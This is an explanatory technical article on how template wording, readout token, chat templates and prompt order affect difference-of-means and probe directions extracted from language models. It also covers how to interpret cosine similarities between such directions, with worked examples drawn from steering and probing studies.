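# How prompt templates and instruction wording change the activation directions extracted from language models

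## What is an activation direction, and where does the prompt come in?

An activation direction is a vector in a language model's internal state space that researchers take to represent a concept, a behaviour or a task. Researchers have published directions for truth, sentiment, refusal and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear), as well as for whole tasks, where the directions are called function vectors. This work relies on the linear representation hypothesis that neural networks encode many features as straight lines in that space, so that moving along a line increases or decreases the feature. Braun (2025) argues in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that the strong form of the hypothesis, in which nearly all features work this way, is almost certainly false for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. There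 is considerable evidence for the weaker claim that a line approximates some features well enough to be useful.

Researchers can measure how far an internal state lies along such a vector, for example to flag statements that the model represents as false. They can also add the vector to the internal state while the model generates text, which can change the output.

Researchers compute a direction from prompts rather than reading it directly from a model's weights. A person chooses the text around each example, and the same method applied to the same examples can return a different vector when that text changes. The size of the difference and whether it matters for behaviour are empirical questions, and most of the evidence comes from open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

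### From a sentence to a vector

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) uses a set of 1,594 statements, half true and half false, that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark compiled earlier. The statements all have the same form, for example "The city of Paris is in France." The first step in getting a direction is to put the statement into a template, which is the fixed text around an example, including any instruction, field labels and answer cue. The simplest template adds nothing, so the model receives the bare sentence. Another begins with "Is the following correct?", gives the sentence on a new line and ends with "Answer:".

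A tokenizer then cuts the prompt into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks), and the model turns each token into a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model in the study, that list has 4,096 entries. The list passes through 32 layers, each of which reads it and adds to it. This running list is the residual stream. An activation is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer. A prompt of ten tokens therefore yields 320 residual-stream activations, counting one after each layer, and the researcher has to choose which of them to use.

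The readout position is the token where researchers record activations. In models of this kind, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so only the last token can draw on the whole prompt. Poulis and colleagues record there. The last token is the full stop in the bare sentence and the colon after "Answer" in the version with the question.

The remaining steps are repetition and subtraction. Write $T(x)$ for statement $x$ placed in template $T$, and $h(T(x))$ for the activation at the chosen layer and readout position. With $X^+$ the true statements and $X^-$ the false ones, the difference of means is

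$$d_T = \frac{1}{|X^+|}\sum_{x \in X^+} h(T(x)) \;-\; \frac{1}{|X^-|}\sum_{x \in X^-} h(T(x)).$$

The subtraction cancels whatever both groups share equally, such as the topic of cities or a constant offset that the template adds to every activation. It leaves the average difference between true and false statements in that template. Both sums depend on the template $T$, which is easy to forget once we drop the subscript and call the result "the truth direction".

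Two other methods are common. One trains a linear probe, a linear classifier that tells true from false statements by their activations, and uses its weight vector as the direction. *Representation Engineering* (Zou et al., 2023) instead subtracts activations in pairs and takes the first principal component of the differences, the line along which they vary most, as a "reading vector". These methods can give different directions even from the same activations. As Braun points out, the difference of means depends only on the centres of the two groups, whereas a probe is trained to separate the groups as well as possible. Measuring how a template changes a direction therefore requires using the same method throughout.

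### Using and comparing directions

Steering means adding a multiple of the vector to the model's activations during generation:

$$h \;\mapsto\; h + \lambda d.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of steering, and a negative value reverses its direction. Braun steers Llama 2-7B-Chat at layer 13, at every step of generation, with vectors built from 250 pairs of prompts. The test prompts are questions with two possible answers. Before picking a token, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each candidate. Braun measures the effect of steering as the change in the gap between the two answers' logits.

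A test of this sort supports a stronger conclusion than a probe does. A probe that sorts true from false statements shows that the activations correlate with truth. Zou and colleagues reserve causal claims for experiments that manipulate the activations and observe the effect.

To compare two directions, researchers mostly use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

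The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, it is harder to judge what counts as a low value than this scale suggests. Cosine similarity also ignores length, which matters for steering. Two vectors can have a cosine of 1 even if one is twice as long and therefore shifts the activations twice as far at the same $\lambda$.

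### What a researcher chooses when writing a template

A template looks like packaging, and papers often treat it that way. It bundles at least seven decisions, shown here for the Paris sentence.

| Choice | What it settles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | What the model should do with the statement | none; "Is the following correct?"; "Read the following sentence." |
| Order of parts | Whether the instruction comes before or after the statement | question first; question last |
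| Field labels | Names for the parts, with their casing and separators | "Statement: …"; "STATEMENT - …" |
| Answer cue | Text that invites a reply | none; "Answer:"; "True or false?" |
| System prompt | Text before the conversation that sets the model's role or rules | none; "You are a careful fact-checker." |
| Chat template | Special tokens that mark the turns of user and assistant in an instruction-tuned model | plain text; the statement inside a user's turn |
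| Readout position | The token at which one records activations | the full stop; the colon after "Answer" |

Readout position is the choice of which token's activation to record. It adds no text, but it belongs in the table because changing the text usually changes the position too. Adding "Answer:" to the bare sentence changes the last token from a full stop to a colon, so a comparison of the two templates changes both the wording and the recorded token. Poulis and colleagues therefore also ran a version that ends in "Answer." and another that keeps the question but has no cue. The effect of order also depends on the readout position. If the question follows the statement and the readout is at the statement's full stop, the question cannot affect the activation, because it comes later.

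Zou and colleagues use a template to have the model consider the amount of a concept, such as truthfulness, in a passage. The template ends just before the amount would be given. One can record activations at the word for the concept or at the last token, and they use the last token by default. They call the design of the stimulus and task a critical step, and report that vivid examples alone do not guarantee a strong response in the activations.

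The true and false statements about cities all go into the same template, so the contrast comes from the statements. In some studies, the template itself creates the contrast. Braun, for example, builds some pairs in which the question is identical but the instruction differs, with one version encouraging a behaviour and the other discouraging it. Braun's prompts can include an answer already filled in, an instruction, five worked examples, or any combination of these, which gives seven usable prompt types. Without any of the three, the positive and negative prompts would be identical. When the answer is filled in, Braun records activations at the answer token; otherwise, Braun records them at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. A vector from one prompt type may therefore reflect an answer just given, while a vector from another may reflect an instruction still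 to be followed, even though both are named after the same behaviour.

Researchers knew that a model's outputs vary with details of the prompt before anyone compared directions, so it was natural to ask whether directions vary too. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured accuracy gaps of up to 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B between formats with the same meaning. It is still unclear how much of this sensitivity comes from the models themselves. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, traced much of the reported sensitivity to rigid scoring of answers, while Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that the interaction between phrasing and example accounts for 54% of per-example variability on average across four models.

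### Two questions that are easy to run together

A direction can depend on the template in two senses. Extraction sensitivity is how much the direction changes when the template used to extract it changes. To measure it, researchers compute $d_A$ and $d_B$ from the same statements in templates A and B and take the cosine between them. Cross-template transfer is how well a direction extracted with one template works on prompts in another. To test it, researchers compute only $d_A$, apply it to prompts in template B, and check whether it still separates true from false statements or steers the model.

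As an invented example, suppose a model's activations have only three entries, and each statement's activation equals the mean of its group. A researcher extracts $d_A$ from template A and uses it as a detector by taking the dot product of an activation with $d_A$ and labelling the statement true if the result is above zero.

| Template | Mean for true statements | Mean for false statements | Difference of means | Cosine with $d_A$ | Detector scores (true / false) |
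|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 3, 0) | (−1, −3, 0) | (2, 6, 0) | 1 | 20 / −20 |
| B | (1, 0, 3) | (−1, 0, −3) | (2, 0, 6) | 0.1 | 2 / −2 |
| C | (21, 3, 0) | (19, −3, 0) | (2, 6, 0) | 1 | 60 / 20 |

Template B yields a vector nearly perpendicular to the one from template A. The direction from A is still useful there, because the detector labels every statement in B correctly. The two vectors share their first entry, and that small overlap is enough when the activations have no scatter. Template C yields exactly the same vector as A but shifts all activations by 20 in the first entry. The subtraction removes the shift, so the cosine is 1. However, the detector still uses the cut-off set with template A, so it labels every statement true and gets half of them wrong.

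Whether template C counts as a failure depends on the measure. Many studies report AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, with 0.5 as chance. AUROC depends only on ranking, and in template C every true statement still outranks every false one, so the AUROC would be 1. It would fall if the template also scattered the activations widely along $d_A$ for reasons unrelated to truth. Both template C's effect and this scatter can cause errors in a monitor with a fixed alarm threshold, but only the scatter lowers AUROC.

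Steering can also have different effects under two templates that yield the same vector. Adding the vector may change the model's answer under one template but not the other, because the layers after the intervention process the whole prompt, not only the added vector.

Experiments differ in whether they test how similar directions from different templates are or how well a direction works on another template. Poulis and colleagues measure these separately, using cosines between probes trained in different templates and the AUROC of a probe on a template it was not trained on. Braun reports a real case similar to template B, in which vectors for the same behaviours from the seven prompt types had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86 but steered about equally well on average. However, Braun tested every vector in the same standard format, so the experiment doesn't show how well each would work on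 prompts written in the other six.

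## Why would different wording change the direction?

There is a good reason to expect that wording would not matter. Suppose each activation were a sum of three vectors, one for the example, one for the concept and one for the template. For a statement $x$ with label $y$ (true or false) in template $T$,

$$h(T(x)) = e_x + c_y + t_T.$$

The mean over the true statements is then $\bar e_+ + c_+ + t_T$, and the mean over the false ones is $\bar e_- + c_- + t_T$. Subtracting gives

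$$d_T = (\bar e_+ - \bar e_-) + (c_+ - c_-).$$

The template vector appears in both means and cancels, so every template would give the same direction, however strongly it affected individual activations. Unbalanced examples can still make that direction wrong through the first bracket. If the true statements happen to mention larger cities than the false ones, for example, that difference stays in the direction, but it is the same for every template.

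This sum leaves out the possibility that the template changes how the model represents the concept. To allow for that, add an interaction term $m_{y,T}$, which depends on the label and the template together:

$$h(T(x)) = e_x + c_y + t_T + m_{y,T},$$

$$d_T = (\bar e_+ - \bar e_-) + (c_+ - c_-) + (m_{+,T} - m_{-,T}).$$

The vector $t_T$ still cancels, but the last bracket does not. It is non-zero whenever the template moves true statements differently from false ones.

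Suppose the statements are balanced, so that the first bracket is zero, and the concept contributes (1, 0, 0). If the interaction contributes (0, 1, 0) in template A and (0, 0, 1) in template B, then template A yields (1, 1, 0) and template B yields (1, 0, 1). Their shared component is (1, 0, 0). The dot product of the two vectors is 1 and each has length $\sqrt{2}$, so their cosine is $1/(\sqrt{2}\cdot\sqrt{2}) = 0.5$. A researcher who used only template A could not tell which part of (1, 1, 0) is shared.

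### Instructions that change what the model computes

A model that receives "The city of Paris is in France." only has to predict how the text continues, which may depend little on whether the sentence is true. If the prompt also contains "Is the following correct?", the model has to judge whether the sentence is correct. Poulis and colleagues expected this difference to change the truth direction, and found that it did.

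Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, measured more generally how changing the instruction affects activations. They gave three language models (OPT-2.7B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B) and three vision-language models the same texts or images with two prompts. For example, they paired 1,920 short stories with both "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?" They recorded activations at the last input token in every layer. That token is the same under both prompts, so differences in activations reflect the instruction rather than the choice of token.

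They then looked for the simplest rule that turns the activations under prompt A into those under prompt B, fitting each candidate on four fifths of the examples and testing it on the rest. The simplest candidate, a translation, adds one constant vector to every activation. More flexible candidates also rotate and rescale the activations, stretch each axis separately, or apply any linear map plus a constant (an affine map). The most flexible is a small neural network.

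These rules have different consequences for a difference of means. If $h_B = M h_A + b$ holds for every example, then

$$d_B = M d_A.$$

The constant $b$ cancels, so a pure translation, where $M$ is the identity, leaves the direction unchanged. Uniform scaling changes only its length. A rotation or a general linear map can turn it, but only if the map acts on the part of the space where $d_A$ lies.

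Translation explained the largest share of the change, especially in early layers. Linear mixing came next, followed by rotation with uniform scaling, and these contributions grew mainly in the middle and late layers. Translation's large share is limited evidence for the additive model, because it is a share of the total change in the activations, and the concept may account for very little of that change. In the example above, suppose the two groups sit symmetrically around zero in template A, and template B also shifts every activation by 20 in the first entry. A true statement then moves by (20, −0.5, 0.5) and a false one by (20, 0.5, −0.5). Translation explains 400/400.5, or 99.9%, of the squared change, but the cosine between the two directions is still 0.5.

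Distances between examples are more informative here, because adding the same constant to every activation doesn't change them. Cheng and Kriegeskorte found that in the upper layers, examples with the same value of an attribute formed tighter and better separated clusters when the prompt was about that attribute, which a constant template term alone cannot produce.

They also tested the rules by replacing the last token's activation under prompt A with its transformed version and letting the model continue. In one case, they gave LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a vision-language model, photographs with the question "What is 2+2?", and the rule was meant to turn this into "How many people are in this image?" After a translation, which is a constant shift, the model answered "two" for two photographs in which it would otherwise have counted zero and five people. With rotation and scaling added, it answered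 "zero" and "five". The constant shift was enough to make the model give a number, but the correct number depended on the image. These outputs were selected, but they fit the pooled results, in which each more flexible rule brought the answers closer to those under prompt B.

Asking about topic and asking about emotion are different tasks, and researchers who swap templates usually make smaller changes to the wording. The size of the resulting change depends on how different the prompts are. It was smallest between questions such as "Does this text express joy?" and "Does this text express sadness?", and largest when one prompt had nothing to do with the text.

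Cheng and Kriegeskorte tested true paraphrases in a smaller experiment. They kept the topic question as prompt A and wrote three rewordings of the emotion question. They fitted the rules to the activations from each rewording, then scored them on held-out stories against the activations from the original wording. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, these rules did about as well as rules fitted to the original wording, except in the earliest layers. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, with questions about artistic style, they came close to matching rules fitted to the original wording only in the deeper layers.

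This suggests that rewording an instruction changes activations much less than replacing it with a different task. But it is weak evidence about directions, because the experiment covers three paraphrases per model in two models, reports its results as curves without numerical values, and extracts no concept direction. Its score also has the same weakness as the 99.9% example, because a large constant shift shared by all the wordings could hide a considerable rotation in the direction for joy or sadness.

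### The readout token

The model uses the activation at a token to predict the next token. It predicts an answer after "Answer:" but a continuation of the text after a full stop. Two templates that end differently can therefore yield different directions even if the instruction is the same.

Similarly, some of the seven prompt types that Braun compared end in an answer, while others stop just before it. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), an earlier workshop paper on that comparison, suggests that the resulting vectors differ because producing an answer token requires different computation from producing the token after it. This is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate this cause, because filling in the answer also adds a new difference in content between the positive and negative prompts.

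*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) provides evidence that activations at different positions serve different functions. Laubrock studied how the training that turns a base model into an assistant changes its judgements, such as whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The prompts put the question after the text. In two models with published checkpoints from several stages of training, Laubrock swapped activations between checkpoints. From the middle layers on, swapping the activations at positions after the text transferred the change in judgement, while swapping those of the text itself did not. By mid-depth, the pattern was much the same for judgements about whether negated statements are true. Although these swaps were between checkpoints rather than templates, they suggest that a vector recorded at the end of a statement may capture information used to make a judgement, while one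 recorded after the question captures the judgement itself.

The position also matters when researchers add a vector back into the model. *Don't Ask* (2026) examines the numerical ratings that models give of their own states. In a LLaMA model with 3 billion parameters, adding a probe's direction before the rating question moved the probe's score on the preceding reply by 9 to 16 standard deviations but barely changed the ratings, except for focus, where it produced 29% of the effect of adding the direction everywhere. Adding it from the question onwards produced 68% to 104% of the full effect. A probe can therefore easily detect a direction at a position where adding it has little influence on the answer.

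A chat template adds special tokens and usually changes the last token. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) compared eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, on ten prompts that invite a model to talk about itself. The base models received the prompts as plain text, and the instruction-tuned models received them both as plain text and in their chat template.

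For each pair, Maczan averaged the middle-layer activations in each condition into a single point and drew a line from the base model's point to that of the instruction-tuned model with its template. Without the template, the instruction-tuned model's point fell between the other two in all eight pairs, on average 38% of the way from the base model's. Removing the template therefore undid, on average, more than half of the difference along this line.

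Maczan treats the 38% as supporting evidence only, because the line captures everything that differs between the conditions. Some of that difference may be in the content of the replies, since the models denied having feelings or abilities in 53% of replies with the template and 36% without it. The 38% also describes average activations, which correspond mostly to $t_T$ in the derivation above. Such a shift cancels in a difference of means, so the 38% is not evidence that any concept direction changed.

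In a second experiment, Maczan computed a direction in three of the models, using prompts in the chat template, by subtracting the average activation without a disclaimer ("I'm just an AI") from the average with one. Maczan then added this direction while the same models ran without the template.

| Model | Disclaimers without template | Without template, vector added | With template, no vector |
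|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28% | 50% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 53% | 52% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52% | 75% | 75% |

The vector clearly works outside the template it came from, which is cross-template transfer. The experiment does not test extraction sensitivity, because Maczan did not extract a second vector without the template for comparison. The close match in the last two columns also does not show that the template works by adding this vector, because the rate depends on the steering strength, which Maczan chose to get a large effect with few broken replies. Maczan also computed the vector from the same ten prompts used to measure disclaimers. As a control in the templated condition, a random vector of equal length had little effect in Llama and Gemma but lowered the disclaimer rate in Qwen by 25 percentage points, for which Maczan has no explanation.

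### Different instructions for the two poles

So far, the positive and negative examples have shared a template. Where the instruction itself creates the contrast, write $T^+$ and $T^-$ for its two versions, such as "Answer honestly" and "Answer with a lie". Even without any interaction, the difference of means is now

$$d = (c_+ - c_-) + (t_{T^+} - t_{T^-}).$$

When the two instructions are worded differently, the template terms no longer cancel. The extracted direction then includes every difference between the wordings, such as length, tone and the presence of a particular noun. Averaging over more questions does not remove these differences, because they are the same in every pair. Another pair of instructions for the same behaviour would differ in other ways and so produce another vector.

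This is not always clearly a fault. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) describes vectors for gratitude and for a feeling of lacking control, built from 506 and 492 texts that people wrote in an earlier study. Each example includes the writing instruction, and the average includes the instruction's tokens. The paper acknowledges that the direction mixes emotional content, topic and instruction wording. This suited its purpose of testing whether a vector could replace the whole writing exercise, because the exercise mixes them too. The mixture would be a problem for a claim to have found the model's representation of gratitude.

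High probe accuracy would not settle such a claim either. In the same study, a probe perfectly separated the emotional examples from the baseline on held-out data at every layer from 10 to 23. If topic or wording alone is enough to identify an example's group, a perfect score is unsurprising and provides little information about emotion.

### The order of the parts

Causal attention lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so a question that follows a statement cannot affect the direction read out at the statement's full stop, at any layer. If the question comes first, every token of the statement can draw on it.

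| Order | Readout at the end of the statement | Readout at an answer cue after both parts |
|---|---|---|
| Statement, then question | Draws on the statement only, so the question has no effect | Draws on both; the model processed the statement without the question |
| Question, then statement | Draws on both | Draws on both; the model processed the statement in light of the question |

In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) tested how the order of a prompt affects answers by giving 21 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters multiple-choice questions about a passage. Average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage before the question and options, and 54.5% with the passage last. The gap shrank to 2.3 points in models that read the whole prompt in both directions before generating an answer, and nearly disappeared in models where every token can draw on every other. Unfamiliar formatting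 was a less likely cause, since base and instruction-tuned models had nearly the same gap and five worked examples raised accuracy in the worse order by only about 3 points.

Ok and Lee also intervened on the activations. In the better order, accuracy fell to 42.5% when they stopped the answer options from drawing on the passage. Copying the options' activations from the better order into the worse one raised accuracy in the worse order by 6 points on average. The same words therefore had different activations in the two orders, and the difference affected the answers.

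Order still affects activations recorded at the last token, even though that token can attend to the whole prompt. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) placed a question before or after an image in prompts to the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B. They compared the activations of the image patches with those for the image on its own, and the mean cosine was 0.91 when the question came after the image and 0.86 when it came before. The 0.91 is below 1 because of a system prompt ahead of the image, since a question that comes after the image cannot affect the patches.

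They then cut the answer position's direct access to one part of the prompt at a time. When the question came last, cutting access to the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, and cutting access to the image had no effect. When the question came first, cutting access to the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 points, and cutting access to the question made no significant difference. The model computed its answer from different parts of the prompt depending on their order, so a direction recorded at the answer position would probably change too.

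That last step is an inference. No published experiment appears to extract a direction for the same concept from the same examples in both orders and compare the two vectors. The experiment would be simple to run with true and false statements. Both versions would need to end in the same answer cue, so that the readout token stays fixed while the order changes. A second readout at the end of the statement would check the setup, because when the statement comes first, the direction extracted there must have a cosine of 1 with the bare-sentence direction, apart from rounding error.

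## What does a low cosine similarity between two directions show?

Suppose someone runs this experiment and the directions from the two orders have a cosine similarity of 0.3. Two unrelated directions would usually have a much lower cosine, and two measurements of the same direction would have a much higher one. Interpreting the 0.3 properly requires estimating both reference values.

### The chance level

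Two vectors with random directions in a space of $d$ dimensions have an average cosine of 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. If the first vector lies along the first axis and the second has length 1, their cosine is the second vector's first entry. The squares of that vector's $d$ entries add up to 1, and they all have the same average because its direction is random, so each square is $1/d$ on average. With 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.3 is about 19 standard deviations above zero.

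But two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.3 are also far from aligned, with an angle of about 73 degrees between them. If a researcher steers with $d_A$ instead of an equally long $d_B$, the activations move only 30% as far along $d_B$, and most of the shift is perpendicular to it.

In a high-dimensional space, one should expect cosines near zero by default. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) describe earlier reports that the directions for different concepts are perpendicular as trivially true in high dimensions. A cosine of 0.01 between the directions extracted with two templates shows that the directions don't match, but it is not evidence that the model keeps two separate representations of truth.

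The figure of 0.016 assumes that every direction is equally likely. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so two unrelated differences of means tend to lie along the directions with the most variance, and their cosine can be large by chance. If all the variance were spread evenly over 50 of the 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation would be $1/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.14, and 0.3 would be only about two standard deviations from zero. When the variances $v_i$ along the main axes are unequal, $(\sum v_i)^2 / \sum v_i^2$ gives a rough effective number of dimensions to use in place of $d$.

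This number differs between models and even between checkpoints of one model. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, tracked a related measure, the effective rank, in the OLMo and Pythia families of open models. They found that it went through three distinct phases during pretraining rather than following a steady trend.

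Measuring the chance level is therefore safer than calculating it. One way is to assign the labels "true" and "false" to the statements at random, extract a direction in each template, compute the cosine between the two directions, and repeat this many times. The random labels have to differ between the templates, because otherwise both directions would reflect the same accidental differences between the groups of statements, and their cosine could be close to 1 without any concept being involved.

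A stricter baseline is the cosine with the direction for an unrelated concept in the same template, such as whether a statement is about Europe. If the truth direction from template A has a cosine of 0.3 with the truth direction from template B and 0.25 with the Europe direction from template A, the 0.3 is weak evidence that the two truth directions share anything specific to truth.

### How much of the direction is shared

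In the example with the interaction term, each template's direction was a shared component plus a template-specific one. Write $d_A = s + u_A$ and $d_B = s + u_B$. Suppose the specific components are perpendicular to $s$ and to each other, and that each has a squared length $r$ times that of $s$. The dot product of the two directions is then $\lVert s \rVert^2$, because all the other products are zero, and each direction has squared length $(1+r)\lVert s \rVert^2$. Hence

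$$\cos(d_A, d_B) = \frac{\lVert s \rVert^2}{(1+r)\lVert s \rVert^2} = \frac{1}{1+r}.$$

| Cosine between templates | Angle | $r$ | Cosine of each direction with the shared component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| 0.7 | 46° | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 73° | 2.3 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 84° | 9.0 | 0.32 |

At a cosine of 0.3, the template-specific component of each direction has about 2.3 times the squared length of the shared component. Each direction still has a cosine of 0.55 with the shared component, so both are closer to it than to each other.

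Comparing only two directions cannot confirm the assumption behind the table. If both templates end in "Answer:", their specific components probably overlap, and the cosine overstates how much other templates would share. If the specific components partly oppose each other, the cosine understates it. The shared component also may not be the concept, because any imbalance in the examples, such as true statements naming larger cities than false ones, becomes part of both directions and raises the cosine.

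### Sampling noise

A direction also depends on the examples used to extract it. Two researchers who use the same template but different statements get somewhat different vectors, and this noise also lowers the cosine similarity between directions extracted with different templates.

Braun measured how quickly the noise shrinks as the number of pairs grows, using the 36 datasets of two-answer questions and the prompt type with the answer filled in. For each dataset, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs, then drew 25 random subsets at each size from 15 to 150 pairs and compared their vectors with the reference. For most datasets, the mean cosine was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. Braun chose 250 pairs for the main experiments.

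The subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, which flatters these figures, because a subset and its reference share some of their noise. A simple model gives an idea of how much. Treat each pair's difference as the true mean difference plus independent noise, and let $\tau$ be the average squared length of that noise relative to the squared length of the true mean difference. Averaging over $n$ pairs reduces it to $\tau/n$. This gives approximately

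$$\cos_{\text{subset of } N} = \sqrt{\frac{1+\tau/N}{1+\tau/n}}, \qquad \cos_{\text{separate sets}} = \frac{1}{1+\tau/n}.$$

A dataset that only just reaches a cosine of 0.9 with 100 of the 500 pairs has a $\tau$ of about 31. Vectors from two separate sets of pairs would then have a cosine of about 0.76 if each set had 100 pairs, and about 0.89 if each had 250.

Most datasets did better than this borderline case. Braun reports that the individual differences are on average about twice as long as their mean vector in the datasets that steer best, and more than four times as long in those that steer worst. If the lengths don't vary much, $\tau$ is roughly this ratio squared, minus 1, which gives 3 for a ratio of two and 15 for a ratio of four. Two separate sets of 250 pairs would then give cosines of 0.99 and 0.94, respectively. This roughly fits Braun's remark that vectors from repeated draws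 of 200 to 500 pairs had cosines above 0.99, although draws of that size from datasets of 1,000 examples overlap. Braun found that with 5 to 30 pairs, noise hid the differences between prompt types.

Noise of this size cannot lower the cosine between two estimates of the same direction to 0.3. If it could, vectors from separate sets of examples within each template would also have a cosine of about 0.3.

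To correct for the noise, split the examples in half, extract a direction from each half in the same template, and take the cosine between the two. Call this split-half cosine $\rho_A$ for template A and $\rho_B$ for template B. The corrected value is

$$\cos_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\cos(d_A, d_B)}{\sqrt{\rho_A\,\rho_B}}.$$

Statisticians use the same formula to correct correlations between imperfect measurements. It works because independent noise leaves the dot product unchanged on average but makes both vectors longer, and dividing by the denominator corrects for the extra length. If the observed cosine is 0.30 and both split-half cosines are 0.95, the corrected value is 0.30/0.95, or about 0.32.

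The formula assumes that the noise is independent between the templates. If both directions come from the same statements, their noise can be correlated, which can make the corrected cosine too high. Extracting $d_A$ from one half of the statements and $d_B$ from the other avoids this, and it also matches the sample size used for the split-half cosines. For vectors extracted from twice as many examples, $2\rho/(1+\rho)$ should replace $\rho$. This raises the value from 0.95 to 0.97 and lowers the corrected cosine from 0.32 to 0.31.

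### Why fast convergence is not stability across templates

A high split-half cosine shows that more examples in the same template would hardly change the vector, but the direction may still depend heavily on the prompt type. In Braun's experiments, when an encouraging or discouraging instruction created the contrast and no answer was filled in, vectors from only 10 pairs reached cosines above 0.95 for most datasets. Yet cosines between vectors from different prompt types were as low as 0.07.

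The instruction can explain the speed, because its two wordings differ in the same way in every pair. Averaging shrinks the noise but keeps that difference, whether or not it is related to the behaviour.

Suppose the behaviour contributes a vector of length 1 to each pair's difference, and the noise in a single pair has squared length 9. The mean differences from two separate sets of 10 pairs then have a cosine of about $1/(1+0.9)$, or 0.53. If the instruction also adds a constant vector of length 3, perpendicular to the first, the squared length of the true mean difference rises from 1 to 10, and the cosine between the two sets rises to $10/10.9$, or 0.92. The average now converges much faster, but to a vector whose cosine with the behaviour's own direction is only 0.32.

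Braun's more favourable explanation is that the instruction may evoke the behaviour more consistently, so the pairs agree because the model represents the same behaviour each time. Convergence curves would look the same if the pairs agreed because of their wording. Across the 36 datasets, closer agreement between pairs went with better steering, but the prompt types that converged fastest didn't steer clearly better than the others. That pattern is easier to explain if the directions from those prompts partly represent the wording.

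### Probes can differ when the class means agree

The directions discussed so far are differences of means. Many studies instead compare the weight vectors of linear probes, and a low cosine similarity between two such vectors has more possible causes.

One possible reason for a low cosine similarity is that the training data don't determine the weights. With 1,594 statements, the training activations span at most 1,594 of the 4,096 dimensions. Changing the weight vector in the remaining dimensions, of which there are at least 2,502, doesn't change its score on any training example. Even within the span, many different weight vectors separate the two groups perfectly. The training method selects one of them, usually through regularisation, a penalty that favours small weights. A different penalty or a few different examples can produce a different weight vector.

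In datasets that steered poorly, Braun found that the positive and negative activations overlapped heavily along the difference of means but barely overlapped along directions found by trained linear classifiers. This separation means little, because Braun trained the classifiers on 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions and measured separation on those same activations. With fewer points than dimensions, some direction will almost always separate them, even if the labels are random.

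More data does not remove the other cause, which is that a probe also responds to scatter. Linear discriminant analysis, one of the methods Braun used, has an explicit formula:

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-),$$

where $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the group means and $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the groups. The inverse gives less weight to axes along which the activations scatter widely.

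Suppose activations are two-dimensional and the difference of means is (1, 1) in both template A and template B. The standard deviations along the two axes are 1 and 3 in A, and 3 and 1 in B. The probe weights are then proportional to (1, 1/9) in A and (1/9, 1) in B. Their cosine is 0.22, although the differences of means are identical and would steer the model identically. The low cosine reflects a real effect of the template on the scatter of the activations, not on the contrast between true and false statements. Anyone who reports a low cosine between probes should therefore also report the cosine between the differences of means from the same activations.

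The cosine between a probe and a steering vector also depends on how the activation axes are scaled. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the two respond in opposite ways to a change of scale. If the first entry of every activation is multiplied by 3, the first entry of a steering vector computed as a difference of means also triples, but the first weight of a probe has to shrink to a third to keep giving the same scores. A penalty on the size of the weights adds to the dependence on scale, because a penalised probe trained on the rescaled activations will generally give different scores.

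### The choice of inner product

Even when both directions are differences of means, the angle between them depends on the choice of inner product, which is the rule for multiplying two vectors to get lengths and angles. The usual cosine uses the dot product, which weights every axis equally, but other inner products are possible.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, show that training does not single one out at the end of the model. There the model computes the logit of each word $w$ as the dot product of the final activation $h$ and a vector $g_w$ for that word. For any invertible matrix $A$,

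$$h^\top g_w = (A^{-\top}h)^\top (A\,g_w),$$

so transforming the activations one way and the word vectors the other way leaves every prediction unchanged. The angles do change. Suppose two directions in the activations are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. Multiply the first entry of every activation by 3 and divide the first entry of every word vector by 3. The directions become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8, and the model still makes exactly the same predictions.

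Park and colleagues propose to choose the inner product by meaning. Two concepts that can vary freely of each other, such as whether a word is English or French and whether it refers to a man or a woman ("king" or "queen"), should have perpendicular directions. They call an inner product with this property causal. Under the assumption that such concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, they arrive at an estimate for directions $u$ and $v$ between word vectors:

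$$\langle u, v \rangle_C = u^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(g)^{-1}\,v,$$

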